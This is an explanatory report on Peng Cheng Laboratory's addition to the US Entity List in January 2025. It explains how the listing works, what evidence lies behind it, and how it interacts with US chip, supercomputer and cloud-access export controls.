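# Peng Cheng Laboratory on the US Entity List and its export-control consequences

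## What is Peng Cheng Laboratory, and what does the Entity List do?

Peng Cheng Laboratory is a state-backed research institution in Shenzhen that runs the Pengcheng Cloud Brain series of large AI computers and trains large AI models. On 6 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with specified US-controlled items without a licence. The department said the laboratory had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. Supplying the laboratory requires a licence for everything under US export jurisdiction, and officials refuse applications by default. By the time of the listing, the laboratory had been a partner of Huawei, whose Ascend processors it uses, for about five years.

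The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen founded the laboratory in 2018. It belongs to China's national laboratory system, a group of state institutes that is important to the country's AI research, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The laboratory is officially a "new type of research and development institution", meant to bring together talent, money and equipment. Its director is the computer scientist Gao Wen, whose projects include redesigning the "city brain", a system for managing a city, to use less computing power.

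The laboratory is best known for its computing infrastructure. It lends computing power to companies and universities, and Huawei and Baidu have trained large language models with its help. It also uses the Cloud Brain to run Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. Several divisions study networks, partly for aerospace and unmanned vehicles. For cyber security, the laboratory has what MERICS considers one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated computer network for training and testing. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, was behind the range's creation. The laboratory also has many foreign contacts through technical standard-setting and joint research. MERICS counts 556 AI papers that its researchers wrote with Europe-based colleagues up to 2022.

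### How a name gets on the list, and off it

The Entity List is a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use (civilian and military) goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Listed parties must be foreign, and can be companies, research institutions, government bodies or individuals, according to BIS's *Entity List*.

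The legal test for adding a party to the Entity List is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*. The government must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The bureau proposed this test in 2007 and adopted it in August 2008.

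This standard is much lower than proof of an offence, since the party need not have broken any law and a significant risk of future involvement is enough. That risk can come from circumstances outside the party's control, such as its government preventing US officials from checking how it uses American goods. Section 744.11 gives five examples of qualifying conduct, including supporting terrorism, producing conventional weapons contrary to US interests, and obstructing such a check, but BIS can also list a party for other conduct. BIS must have facts to support a listing, but the section doesn't require it to publish them.

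The End-User Review Committee decides on changes to the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Since November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) has called the Defense member the Department of War. The Bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the voting rules. Any member can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days of receiving the proposal unless all members agree to wait. Adding a party requires a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote. A department that loses a vote can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.

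A party being considered for the Entity List has no role in the decision. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can add a party without advance notice or public comment, so the party's first formal chance to reply comes after it is listed. It can then write to the committee's chair to ask for removal, which BIS may grant if the party has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it. Any one department on the committee can block the request, unless another department escalates the dispute and wins. The party has no further appeal under the EAR.

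The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so an entity can be removed without requesting it. But removals are rare. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports 143 additions between March and October 2025 and one removal in November.

### What the licence requirement covers

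A listing imposes a licence requirement on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined it, is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a transfer to a new user within the same foreign country. So a manufacturer in Texas, a distributor in Singapore and a reseller in Shenzhen all need a licence to supply the laboratory with the same American component. The requirement applies whether the laboratory is the buyer, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user, so ordering through an unlisted trading company does not avoid it.

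Everything then depends on whether the item is "subject to the EAR", that is, within US export jurisdiction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security definition this takes in:

- anything physically in the United States, including goods merely passing through;
- anything of US origin, wherever in the world it now is;
- foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (for some items, any amount at all);
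- certain foreign-made items produced with specified US technology or software, or in plants that depend on it, under what exporters call the foreign direct product rule.

An item does not have to be sensitive to fall under these headings. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods with their own export classifications, and everything else in its jurisdiction, such as ordinary laboratory glassware, is classed as EAR99. Most Chinese buyers can receive EAR99 goods without a licence, but a party whose entry covers all items subject to the EAR needs one. This is the main difference between a listing that broad and the US rules on advanced chips, which depend on how powerful the chip is. A listing also leaves every other export control in force.

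Licence exceptions normally let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdraws these exceptions for listed parties, with narrow carve-outs that do not concern the laboratory. Exporters may still apply for a licence, but under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

### What a listing leaves alone

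The Entity List does not freeze assets. The Treasury Department does that through a separate list, the Specially Designated Nationals list. The export rules in eCFR's *Part 744* cover people on the Treasury's list in a separate section, and being added to one list does not automatically put someone on the other.

A listing does not ban purchases from the laboratory. The licence requirement applies only when a listed party buys, receives or uses an item, so a foreign firm can pay the laboratory for software or a research service without asking BIS. The firm would need a licence if the deal required it to send American equipment, or unpublished American technology, to the laboratory in Shenzhen.

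Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it with no restriction on sharing it further, for instance from an open library or through a subscription that anyone may buy. Information that arises from fundamental research is also exempt, as are the contents of patents and ordinary university courses. The laboratory's researchers can therefore go on reading American papers, downloading most open-source software (encryption software has special rules) and writing joint articles with colleagues abroad. The exemption does not extend beyond information and software, so an American server needs a licence even if the laboratory would use it only for open research.

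BIS long applied a listing only to the names and addresses printed in it, not to their subsidiaries. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties own half or more. About six weeks later, during trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of the laboratory can receive American goods on ordinary terms, provided that the goods are not really for the laboratory.

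### The laboratory's entry

BIS listed the laboratory through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule that added 13 parties: 11 from China, one from Burma and one from Pakistan. The agency filed the text on Friday 3 January 2025, and the rule took effect on the Monday. These are the terms of the entry:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Peng Cheng Laboratory |
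| Five aliases | Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology; Pengcheng Laboratory; Pengcheng Lab; Peng Cheng Lab; PCL |
| Shenzhen addresses | (1) No. 2 Xingke First Street, Nanshan District, Shenzhen, Guangdong; (2) Building 8, Phase 1, Vanke Cloud City, Liuxiandong, Xili Street, Nanshan District, Shenzhen; (3) Wan Ke Yun Cheng, Yi Qi 8 Dong, Shenzhen |
| Harbin address | Zhigu 2nd Street, Songbei District, Harbin, Heilongjiang, 15000 |
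| Licence requirement | All items subject to the EAR |
| Licence review policy | Presumption of denial |
| Effective date | 6 January 2025 |

Four of the aliases are just alternative spellings and initials. The third Shenzhen address repeats the second in romanised Chinese ("Wan Ke" is Vanke, and "Yi Qi 8 Dong" means Phase 1, Building 8), so the entry covers two sites in Shenzhen and one in Harbin, in the far north-east. The repetition is useful because exporters screen customers by name and address. The Harbin postcode has only five digits, but Chinese postcodes have six.

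Peng Cheng Laboratory's entry has no footnote, which limits its reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses footnotes to mark listed parties for which it claims jurisdiction over a wider range of foreign-made goods. For example, BIS gave one to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, which it linked to the production of chips for high-performance computing, in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). A foreign-made product for Peng Cheng Laboratory needs a licence only if it is subject to the Export Administration Regulations on some other ground.

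Shipments already aboard a carrier on 6 January 2025 under an actual order could go ahead without a licence until 5 February 2025, if they had not needed one before. Any still undelivered at midnight on 5 February required a licence. Goods still in a warehouse on 6 January were not exempt, even under a signed contract.

The laboratory's entry appears unchanged since BIS first published it. The September 2025 rule that listed Shanghai Fudan also corrected typographical errors in 27 older entries, 11 of them Chinese, but not in the laboratory's, whose postcode is too short. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) deleted six aliases from one Chinese entry, which cannot have been the laboratory's because it has only five. All five were still listed in February 2026 in OpenSanctions' *Peng Cheng Laboratory*, a record in a database of sanctions and export-control lists. The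 record also shows the laboratory on an export-control list kept by Taiwan's economics ministry. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS made no additions or removals in the first half of 2026.

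## Why did the Commerce Department list the laboratory?

The Commerce Department accused Peng Cheng Laboratory and six other Chinese institutions, as a group, of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to help modernise China's armed forces, and of having ties to military work such as hypersonic weapons. It has not specified the laboratory's part or published any other reason for listing it. Outside researchers have documented partnerships between the laboratory and military institutions, and suspect that the Chinese military practises cyberattacks on the laboratory's cyber range. It is unknown whether these partnerships or suspicions influenced the department.

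### The published reason

The Bureau of Industry and Security made two accusations against the seven institutions in its January 2025 rule. One is that they acquired and attempted to acquire US-origin items "in support of China's military modernization". BIS named no item, supplier or date. The other is that they have "demonstrable ties to activities of concern", including:

- developing hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound;
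- designing and modelling vehicles in hypersonic flight;
- using proprietary software to model the design of weapons and the damage they do;
- "otherwise supporting" military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military institutions.

BIS did not match the activities to the institutions, so it is unclear whether it meant that every institution had ties to every activity or only that each had ties to at least one. Four of the seven are optics bodies, to judge by their names: the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics, and Physics, the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, Nanjing Simite Optical Instruments and Suzhou Ultranano Precision Optoelectronics. The others, apart from Peng Cheng, are an electronics company in Wuhu and Ji Hua Laboratory, whose alias refers to advanced manufacturing. The last activity listed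 is broad enough that it could be the only one that applies to Peng Cheng. MERICS seems to read the listing this way, since it says the department views the laboratory's work as likely to support military-civil fusion.

The stated reason does not mention AI or computing, and the closest it comes is a reference to modelling. Simulating hypersonic flight or weapons damage can take a lot of computing power, which the laboratory lends to others. A weapons designer could in principle have used its machines, but BIS did not allege this. One of the laboratory's aliases in the entry refers to "Cyberspace Science", but BIS prints aliases to help exporters identify a party, not to explain why it is listed.

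In the same rule, BIS accused four more Chinese companies of acquiring American goods for military modernisation, and it gave more detail about them. It said Chengdu RML Technology, for example, had supplied the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems. It said Hefei Starwave had supplied radio-frequency and microwave products explicitly for military equipment.

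The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used nearly the same passage about hypersonic weapons for seven other entities in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal From the Unverified List* (2022). The 2022 version also mentioned ballistic missile radomes (protective covers for radar antennas) and linked the military-civil fusion work to the PLA's air force and navy. BIS left out both details in 2025.

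BIS used the passage again in a 28 March rule in the Federal Register (2025), for 27 Chinese entities ranging from the Air Force Engineering University to the Beijing Graphene Institute. This version joined the activities with "or", so an entity needed ties to only one of them. The January text has "and", though BIS may have meant the same thing. Because the passage is stock language, it is weak evidence of what any one institution did.

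### Public evidence of military ties

Dakota Cary (2022), in *Downrange*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined five Chinese cyber ranges with ties to the military or security services. One was Peng Cheng's. The best-documented ties are the laboratory's partnerships. By Cary's count it had 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies as partners, including:

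- the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA;
- the Key Laboratory of Science and Technology for National Defense;
- China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned company that supplies the PLA with missiles and satellites;
- China Electronics Technology Group, another state-owned defence company;
- Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has links to state-sponsored hacking campaigns and signed a 2017 agreement with the PLA's cyber and space branch to develop "new combat forces".

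These partnerships are weak evidence of what the laboratory worked on. Cary describes no joint project with a military partner and no contract from the armed forces. The laboratory itself awarded the contracts in the study, including one to the cyber security company Qi An Xin to build a range for AI. The partners also include Peking University, Tsinghua University and the consumer electronics maker Hisense, and Cary compares the list to a "who's who" of Chinese high-tech research. A list that long would probably include some military institutions anyway. The aerospace corporation is the partner closest to the weapons work in the BIS rule, but its missile business is not evidence that the laboratory worked on missiles.

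The suspicion about the cyber range is an inference. A range built for defenders can also be used to practise attacks on the simulated network. The laboratory has ranges for industrial control systems, smart cars, cyber security development and AI. Cary thought the industrial work was aimed at protecting connected factory equipment, which is a civilian and defensive purpose.

Cary nevertheless concluded that the PLA "may" use the laboratory to practise offensive operations. Cary based this on the laboratory's technical capability, its military partners, its association with the Shanghai Jiao Tong professor Li Jianhua, and that university's history of working with China's security services. Li runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory that studies AI for both cyber attack and cyber defence. In 2018 Li published an article on why it is important to be able to recreate networks quickly, an ability that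 also helps in planning attacks. Cary considered Peng Cheng well placed to support AI-aided attack planning, for instance by applying machine learning to simulated attacks.

All of this is circumstantial, since Cary reports no PLA exercise at Peng Cheng. The evidence for a range in Chengdu is stronger because an executive of a cyber range company said that PLA teams had competed there.

MERICS puts the suspicion more firmly, writing that the range "is believed to be used" by the PLA to practise offensive operations. The wording is so close to Cary's that MERICS may be repeating the same judgement rather than adding evidence. MERICS also reports that Fang Binxing, who was behind the range's creation, has called for China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret, effective and robust. It takes this as a sign that the laboratory's cyber work is not purely defensive, though what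 Fang wants is not evidence of what users do on the range.

The evidence on aerospace and unmanned vehicles is thinner. The laboratory researches networks for these fields, which is different from designing hypersonic vehicles, and MERICS names no weapon or military customer. It also reports that about 410 of the laboratory's scientists work in disciplines designated as frontier and strategic, which it thinks are likely to aid military-civil fusion directly. It says other research could be misused, for example media generation for information operations and smart-city work for mass surveillance, but it does not document either use at the laboratory.

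The public evidence best fits BIS's vaguest accusation, that the laboratory supports military-civil fusion. Neither Cary nor MERICS links the laboratory to hypersonic weapons or to modelling weapons damage. The listing can still be lawful because the legal standard is low, and BIS may have unpublished evidence.

### Two listings that did name AI

Ten days after listing Peng Cheng, BIS listed Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large AI models, and nine other companies. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) of 16 January that they advanced China's military modernisation through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", and gave the same reason in its press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). BIS did not accuse Zhipu of acquiring American goods, so AI research was the only reason it gave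 for the listing.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, followed on 25 March. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused the academy and one company of acquiring American goods for military modernisation, and said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". It also gave them a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods.

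| | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Zhipu | Beijing Academy of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 6 January 2025 | 16 January 2025 | 25 March 2025 |
| Accused of acquiring US goods for military modernisation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other stated ground | Ties to activities including hypersonic weapons, weapons modelling and military-civil fusion | Developing and integrating advanced AI research | Developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence |
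| Others given the same reason | Six institutions | Nine companies | One company |
| Footnote 4 | No | No | Yes |

The two AI listings are clearer about the type of work, but they still contain few facts. BIS did not identify a military customer or system for either developer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had cited AI as a reason for listing entities before it listed Peng Cheng. In the December 2022 rule that contained the earlier hypersonics passage, BIS also listed 21 entities as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips, including the chip designer Cambricon and several of its subsidiaries. Its March 2025 press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), again separated AI from military grounds, with 12 entities under AI and supercomputing and 27 under military modernisation, for which hypersonic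 weapons were the main example. The reason given for Peng Cheng matches the military modernisation group, although the laboratory trains large models on its own AI computers.

The department's evidence about Peng Cheng may have had nothing to do with AI, or officials may have chosen a general paragraph because it disclosed less. Public information does not show which explanation, if either, is correct.

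In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in general terms why it treats AI as a military concern. It argued that advanced AI, supported by supercomputing, can make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also mentioned radar, signals intelligence and electronic warfare. This reasoning could easily cover Peng Cheng, but BIS published this explanation nine days after the listing, to explain other rules, and did not mention the laboratory.

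### Objections and the US reply

China's government protested the day after the listing took effect. Xinhua's *China opposes addition of 11 firms in U.S. 'entity list'* (2025) reports that the Commerce Ministry "firmly objects" to all 11 Chinese additions. The ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls, and it promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese entities. In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not mention Peng Cheng or dispute any particular fact. The laboratory does not appear to have responded publicly.

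The two AI developers did respond. Zhipu denied the American claims, according to Digital Watch's *US targets Chinese firms over TSMC chips in Huawei processor*. The Beijing Academy called its listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and asked for its withdrawal, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It also pointed to its openness, citing about 200 released models and more than 600 million downloads (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Releasing models openly does not rebut the charge of working for defence, because armed forces can download them too. But the academy could hardly answer more precisely when BIS had not identified the models or chips it meant.

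Peng Cheng would have even less to answer, because it would have to guess which activity BIS had in mind or deny all of them. It also had no hearing before the decision. These are serious objections to the procedure, but they do not show that the decision was wrong.

The US reply rests on the law. A listing requires specific facts and a committee vote, but the published paragraph gives only the committee's conclusion, so outsiders cannot check the evidence against Peng Cheng. To justify the lack of a hearing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on both the Export Control Reform Act and a general exemption for rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". There are also practical arguments for secrecy, although BIS did not make them in the rule. Publishing evidence could expose intelligence sources, and advance notice would give a party time to stock up.

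Removals from the Entity List are rare. According to the Federal Register, the rule that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear and rare-earth bodies after a review. BIS said this would help energy cooperation with India, but did not say that the original listing had been a mistake. A Chinese state laboratory has no comparable diplomatic advantage.

Much of Peng Cheng's work is civilian, including its joint papers with European researchers and its range for smart cars. US officials do not find this a good defence, because China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to make civilian research available to the armed forces. In the press release on chip rules, a senior Commerce official called the policy itself a national security concern. This argument is too broad, because if sharing research with military institutions is enough, it could justify listing many of China's leading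 universities and laboratories.

BIS could have made a narrower argument for the listing but did not. Cary notes that many of the laboratory's corporate partners were already on the Entity List, so American equipment sent to Peng Cheng might have ended up with them. BIS had listed the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory in 2022 because of the same kind of risk, naming Huawei as one of the possible recipients.

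## What did the listing cut off that earlier chip rules had not?

The listing cut Peng Cheng Laboratory off from ordinary American goods that most Chinese buyers can still get, such as older chips, server parts and licensed software. At first it had little effect on the laboratory's access to the most advanced AI chips, because the United States had restricted those for all of China since October 2022. The gap in access between the laboratory and other Chinese buyers widened in January 2026, when US officials began to consider sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to Chinese customers, on terms that in practice exclude listed ones. But the listing covers fewer foreign-made goods than the listings of some other Chinese laboratories, and it did not stop the laboratory from renting American chips in data centres abroad.

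### How the rules measure a chip

BIS introduced the country-wide controls on 7 October 2022 and added to them on 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025). Any customer in China needs a licence for a chip that falls under ECCN 3A090, the export classification for advanced AI chips. The test uses two numbers:

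- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.
- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits.

Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

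These are the thresholds for data-centre chips since October 2023:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is covered if it matches any one row. The 2022 version had no density test and covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and BIS dropped connection speed from the test in 2023.

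### Three purchases

The difference between the two layers of control is easiest to see in particular purchases. The chip figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Purchase | TPP | Density | Chip rules in January 2025 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | Licence needed, presumption of denial | The same, on a second ground |
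| Nvidia V100 | 125 × 16 = 2,000 | 2,000 ÷ 815 = 2.45 | Normally no licence | Licence needed if subject to the EAR, presumption of denial |
| American-made server power supply | None | None | No licence | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The A100 meets both tests for control under 3A090.a. A supplier already had almost no chance of getting a licence to sell one to the laboratory, so the listing made little practical difference for this chip.

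The V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, falls below every threshold in the earlier chip rules. A Chinese research institute could normally buy one without a licence unless it was for a military user or a supercomputer. The listing ended that option for the laboratory, but it may have left a gap. TSMC makes the V100 in Taiwan, so a card shipped from there to Shenzhen without entering the United States is a foreign-made item. It is also too weak for the foreign direct product rule on advanced chips to cover, so it might fall outside US jurisdiction altogether, although a cautious supplier would probably refuse the order anyway.

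A power supply is not a chip, so the 3A090 test does not apply to it. The listing has its greatest effect on such parts, because a computing centre regularly needs them for repairs. The laboratory can still buy equivalents from Chinese or other foreign makers if the goods are outside US jurisdiction.

Much the same applies to licensed chip-design software. BIS controls exports of the most advanced kind to all of China, but Chinese customers can normally buy the rest. From late May to early July 2025, BIS required licences for design software going to any Chinese customer, then withdrew the requirement. The laboratory needed a licence before, during and after those weeks. The listing's licence requirement also covers updates, so a program the laboratory bought before it was listed will gradually go out of date.

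BIS has historically held that no export occurs when a foreign user runs a program on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code, licence key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The laboratory could therefore use some American software over the internet even though it could not install it.

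The listing also removed one way for the laboratory to get chips in the 3A090.b class. In October 2023 BIS created a licence exception that let exporters ship many of these chips to China after notifying BIS in advance. Exporters cannot use the exception for shipments to listed parties.

### Why the H200 policy leaves the laboratory out

US policy on chips for China has changed several times since the listing, starting with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip there anyway. The government reversed course in July and agreed in August to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. These changes mattered to Nvidia's ordinary Chinese customers, but the laboratory had been under its own presumption of denial since January.

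The H200 is much stronger, with a TPP of about 15,800. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The main conditions are:

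- the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule;
- sales to China do not delay American orders, and shipments to China and Macau are at most half of those to US customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export;
- the buyer screens its own customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

Applicants must also certify that no US control on particular users or uses, including the laboratory's listing, prohibits the sale. BIS made a matching change to section 744.23, which restricts certain end uses, but did not amend section 744.11, the basis of the laboratory's entry.

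The laboratory probably cannot benefit from the provision that the new licensing policy applies when an application meets the criteria of more than one policy. BIS placed this provision in the section on chip controls for whole countries, and the applicant would still have to make the certification.

The new policy covers chips weaker than the H200, so an ordinary Chinese company could now get case-by-case review for an A100 that met the conditions. The laboratory still faces a presumption of denial. The listing therefore cuts off more today than it did in January 2025, although its text is the same.

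Buying H200s second-hand would not solve the problem, because the easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that reexports and transfers within China remain under a presumption of denial. A Chinese company with licensed H200s would need a new licence to pass them to the laboratory.

Trade has largely stalled even for approved customers. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but said in November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. China had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage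 in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland.

### China's own limits on foreign chips

Separately, Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

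Reuters did not name Peng Cheng Laboratory, but a state-backed institution that builds large AI computers is the sort of buyer the Chinese order would cover. If the order does apply, the laboratory could not put Nvidia chips in a new state-funded machine even if BIS removed it from the Entity List. The order would not stop it from buying American software or power supplies, so the US listing remains the main legal obstacle for those goods.

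### Foreign-made goods outside the listing

The laboratory's entry cites only section 744.11. It has no footnote applying an additional foreign direct product rule, which would extend the controls to more foreign-made goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) gave a "footnote 4" designation to Cambricon and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. Peng Cheng, which like the institute is a Chinese state research body, does not have that designation. If a Japanese company designed a network chip and had it made in Taiwan on American equipment, sending the chip to the institute could require a US licence under footnote 4, but sending it to Peng Cheng would not unless the chip was subject to the EAR for another reason.

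The other body, Zhangjiang Laboratory, received a "footnote 5" designation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024). BIS gives this designation to parties that develop or produce advanced chips, or might do so. It extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods in specified export classes. BIS wrote that Zhangjiang was helping to develop or produce chips for military use.

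BIS has not explained why Peng Cheng has neither footnote. It may be because Peng Cheng mainly uses AI chips. That explanation is incomplete, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops models, received footnote 4 two months later, although BIS also accused the academy of developing advanced computing chips.

Foreign-made AI chips are a partial exception, because a separate foreign direct product rule covers chips at the 3A090 level, whoever the buyer is. TSMC therefore cannot avoid US controls by shipping an A100 directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen.

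### Are the laboratory's machines supercomputers?

Since October 2022, section 744.23 has also restricted goods for supercomputers in China, whether or not the owner is on the Entity List. It covers many chips and computers that are too weak to fall under 3A090, but not the simplest goods, such as power supplies in the EAR99 class. A companion foreign direct product rule extends it to foreign-made items. If one of the laboratory's machines counts as a supercomputer, a V100 for that machine needed a licence before the listing, even if it was shipped from Taiwan.

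The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). The laboratory's best-known machine, Pengcheng Cloud Brain II, has an advertised capacity of one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops, but that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, at which AI processors are much faster, so it can't be compared directly with either threshold.

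Cloud Brain II's advertised figure does not establish that the machine meets the definition. The V100 peaks at 125 teraflops (trillion operations a second) at 16-bit precision, 15.7 at 32-bit and 7.8 at 64-bit. A machine with the same ratios that reached one exaflop at 16-bit precision would reach about 126 petaflops at 32-bit and 62 at 64-bit, below both limits. This is only an illustration, because Cloud Brain II uses Huawei's Ascend chips, whose ratios differ.

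Cloud Brain III is a clearer case. Its planned capacity is 16 exaflops at 16-bit precision, which the same conversion puts at about 2,000 petaflops at 32-bit, ten times the limit. At that size, it would very probably qualify even if only part of it fitted within the volume.

### Renting chips abroad

When BIS listed the laboratory, it could still get around both layers of control by renting computing power. According to Wiley, BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The laboratory could not receive an A100 in Shenzhen, but export rules did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from letting it run a model on A100s there.

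BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to customers based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP above 12 million, which is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several sites. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

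The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop buyers from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. The rule is still much looser than a ban, because it allows smaller rentals and requires those who supply or hold the chips, rather than the customer, to get a licence.

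It is also unclear whether the rule covers a state laboratory. Morrison Foerster describes the Chinese customers as "companies", while Wiley uses the broader word "entity". If the rule covers only companies, the laboratory might be able to rent more computing power than a Chinese company could.

The Entity List matters more for H200s inside China. Under the January 2026 policy, a licensed buyer must prevent unauthorised remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's example is use by parties prohibited under part 744, which contains the Entity List. A Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s would therefore have to deny the laboratory access but could serve many unlisted Chinese customers.

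The November rule also makes indirect purchases harder by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because traders might divert them. Some buyers with US headquarters are exempt.

### The laboratory's subsidiaries

The suspended Affiliates Rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners when applying its 50% threshold. If the laboratory owned 30% of a company and another listed institution owned 25%, that company would be subject to the same licence requirements as its owners.

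The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the latest extension four days before the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. It did not explain why it added just two months, and it put off considering the public's comments on the rule. Unless BIS acts again, suppliers will have to start checking who owns their Chinese customers on 11 January 2027.

### Purchases and research contacts

The effect on the laboratory's purchases is hard to measure from outside. US law generally keeps individual licence applications confidential, so BIS's public records do not show whether anyone applied to supply the laboratory or was refused. Even a full record of applications would leave out suppliers that stopped taking its orders. The laboratory's use of Chinese chips does not measure the effect either, because it was using them long before the listing.

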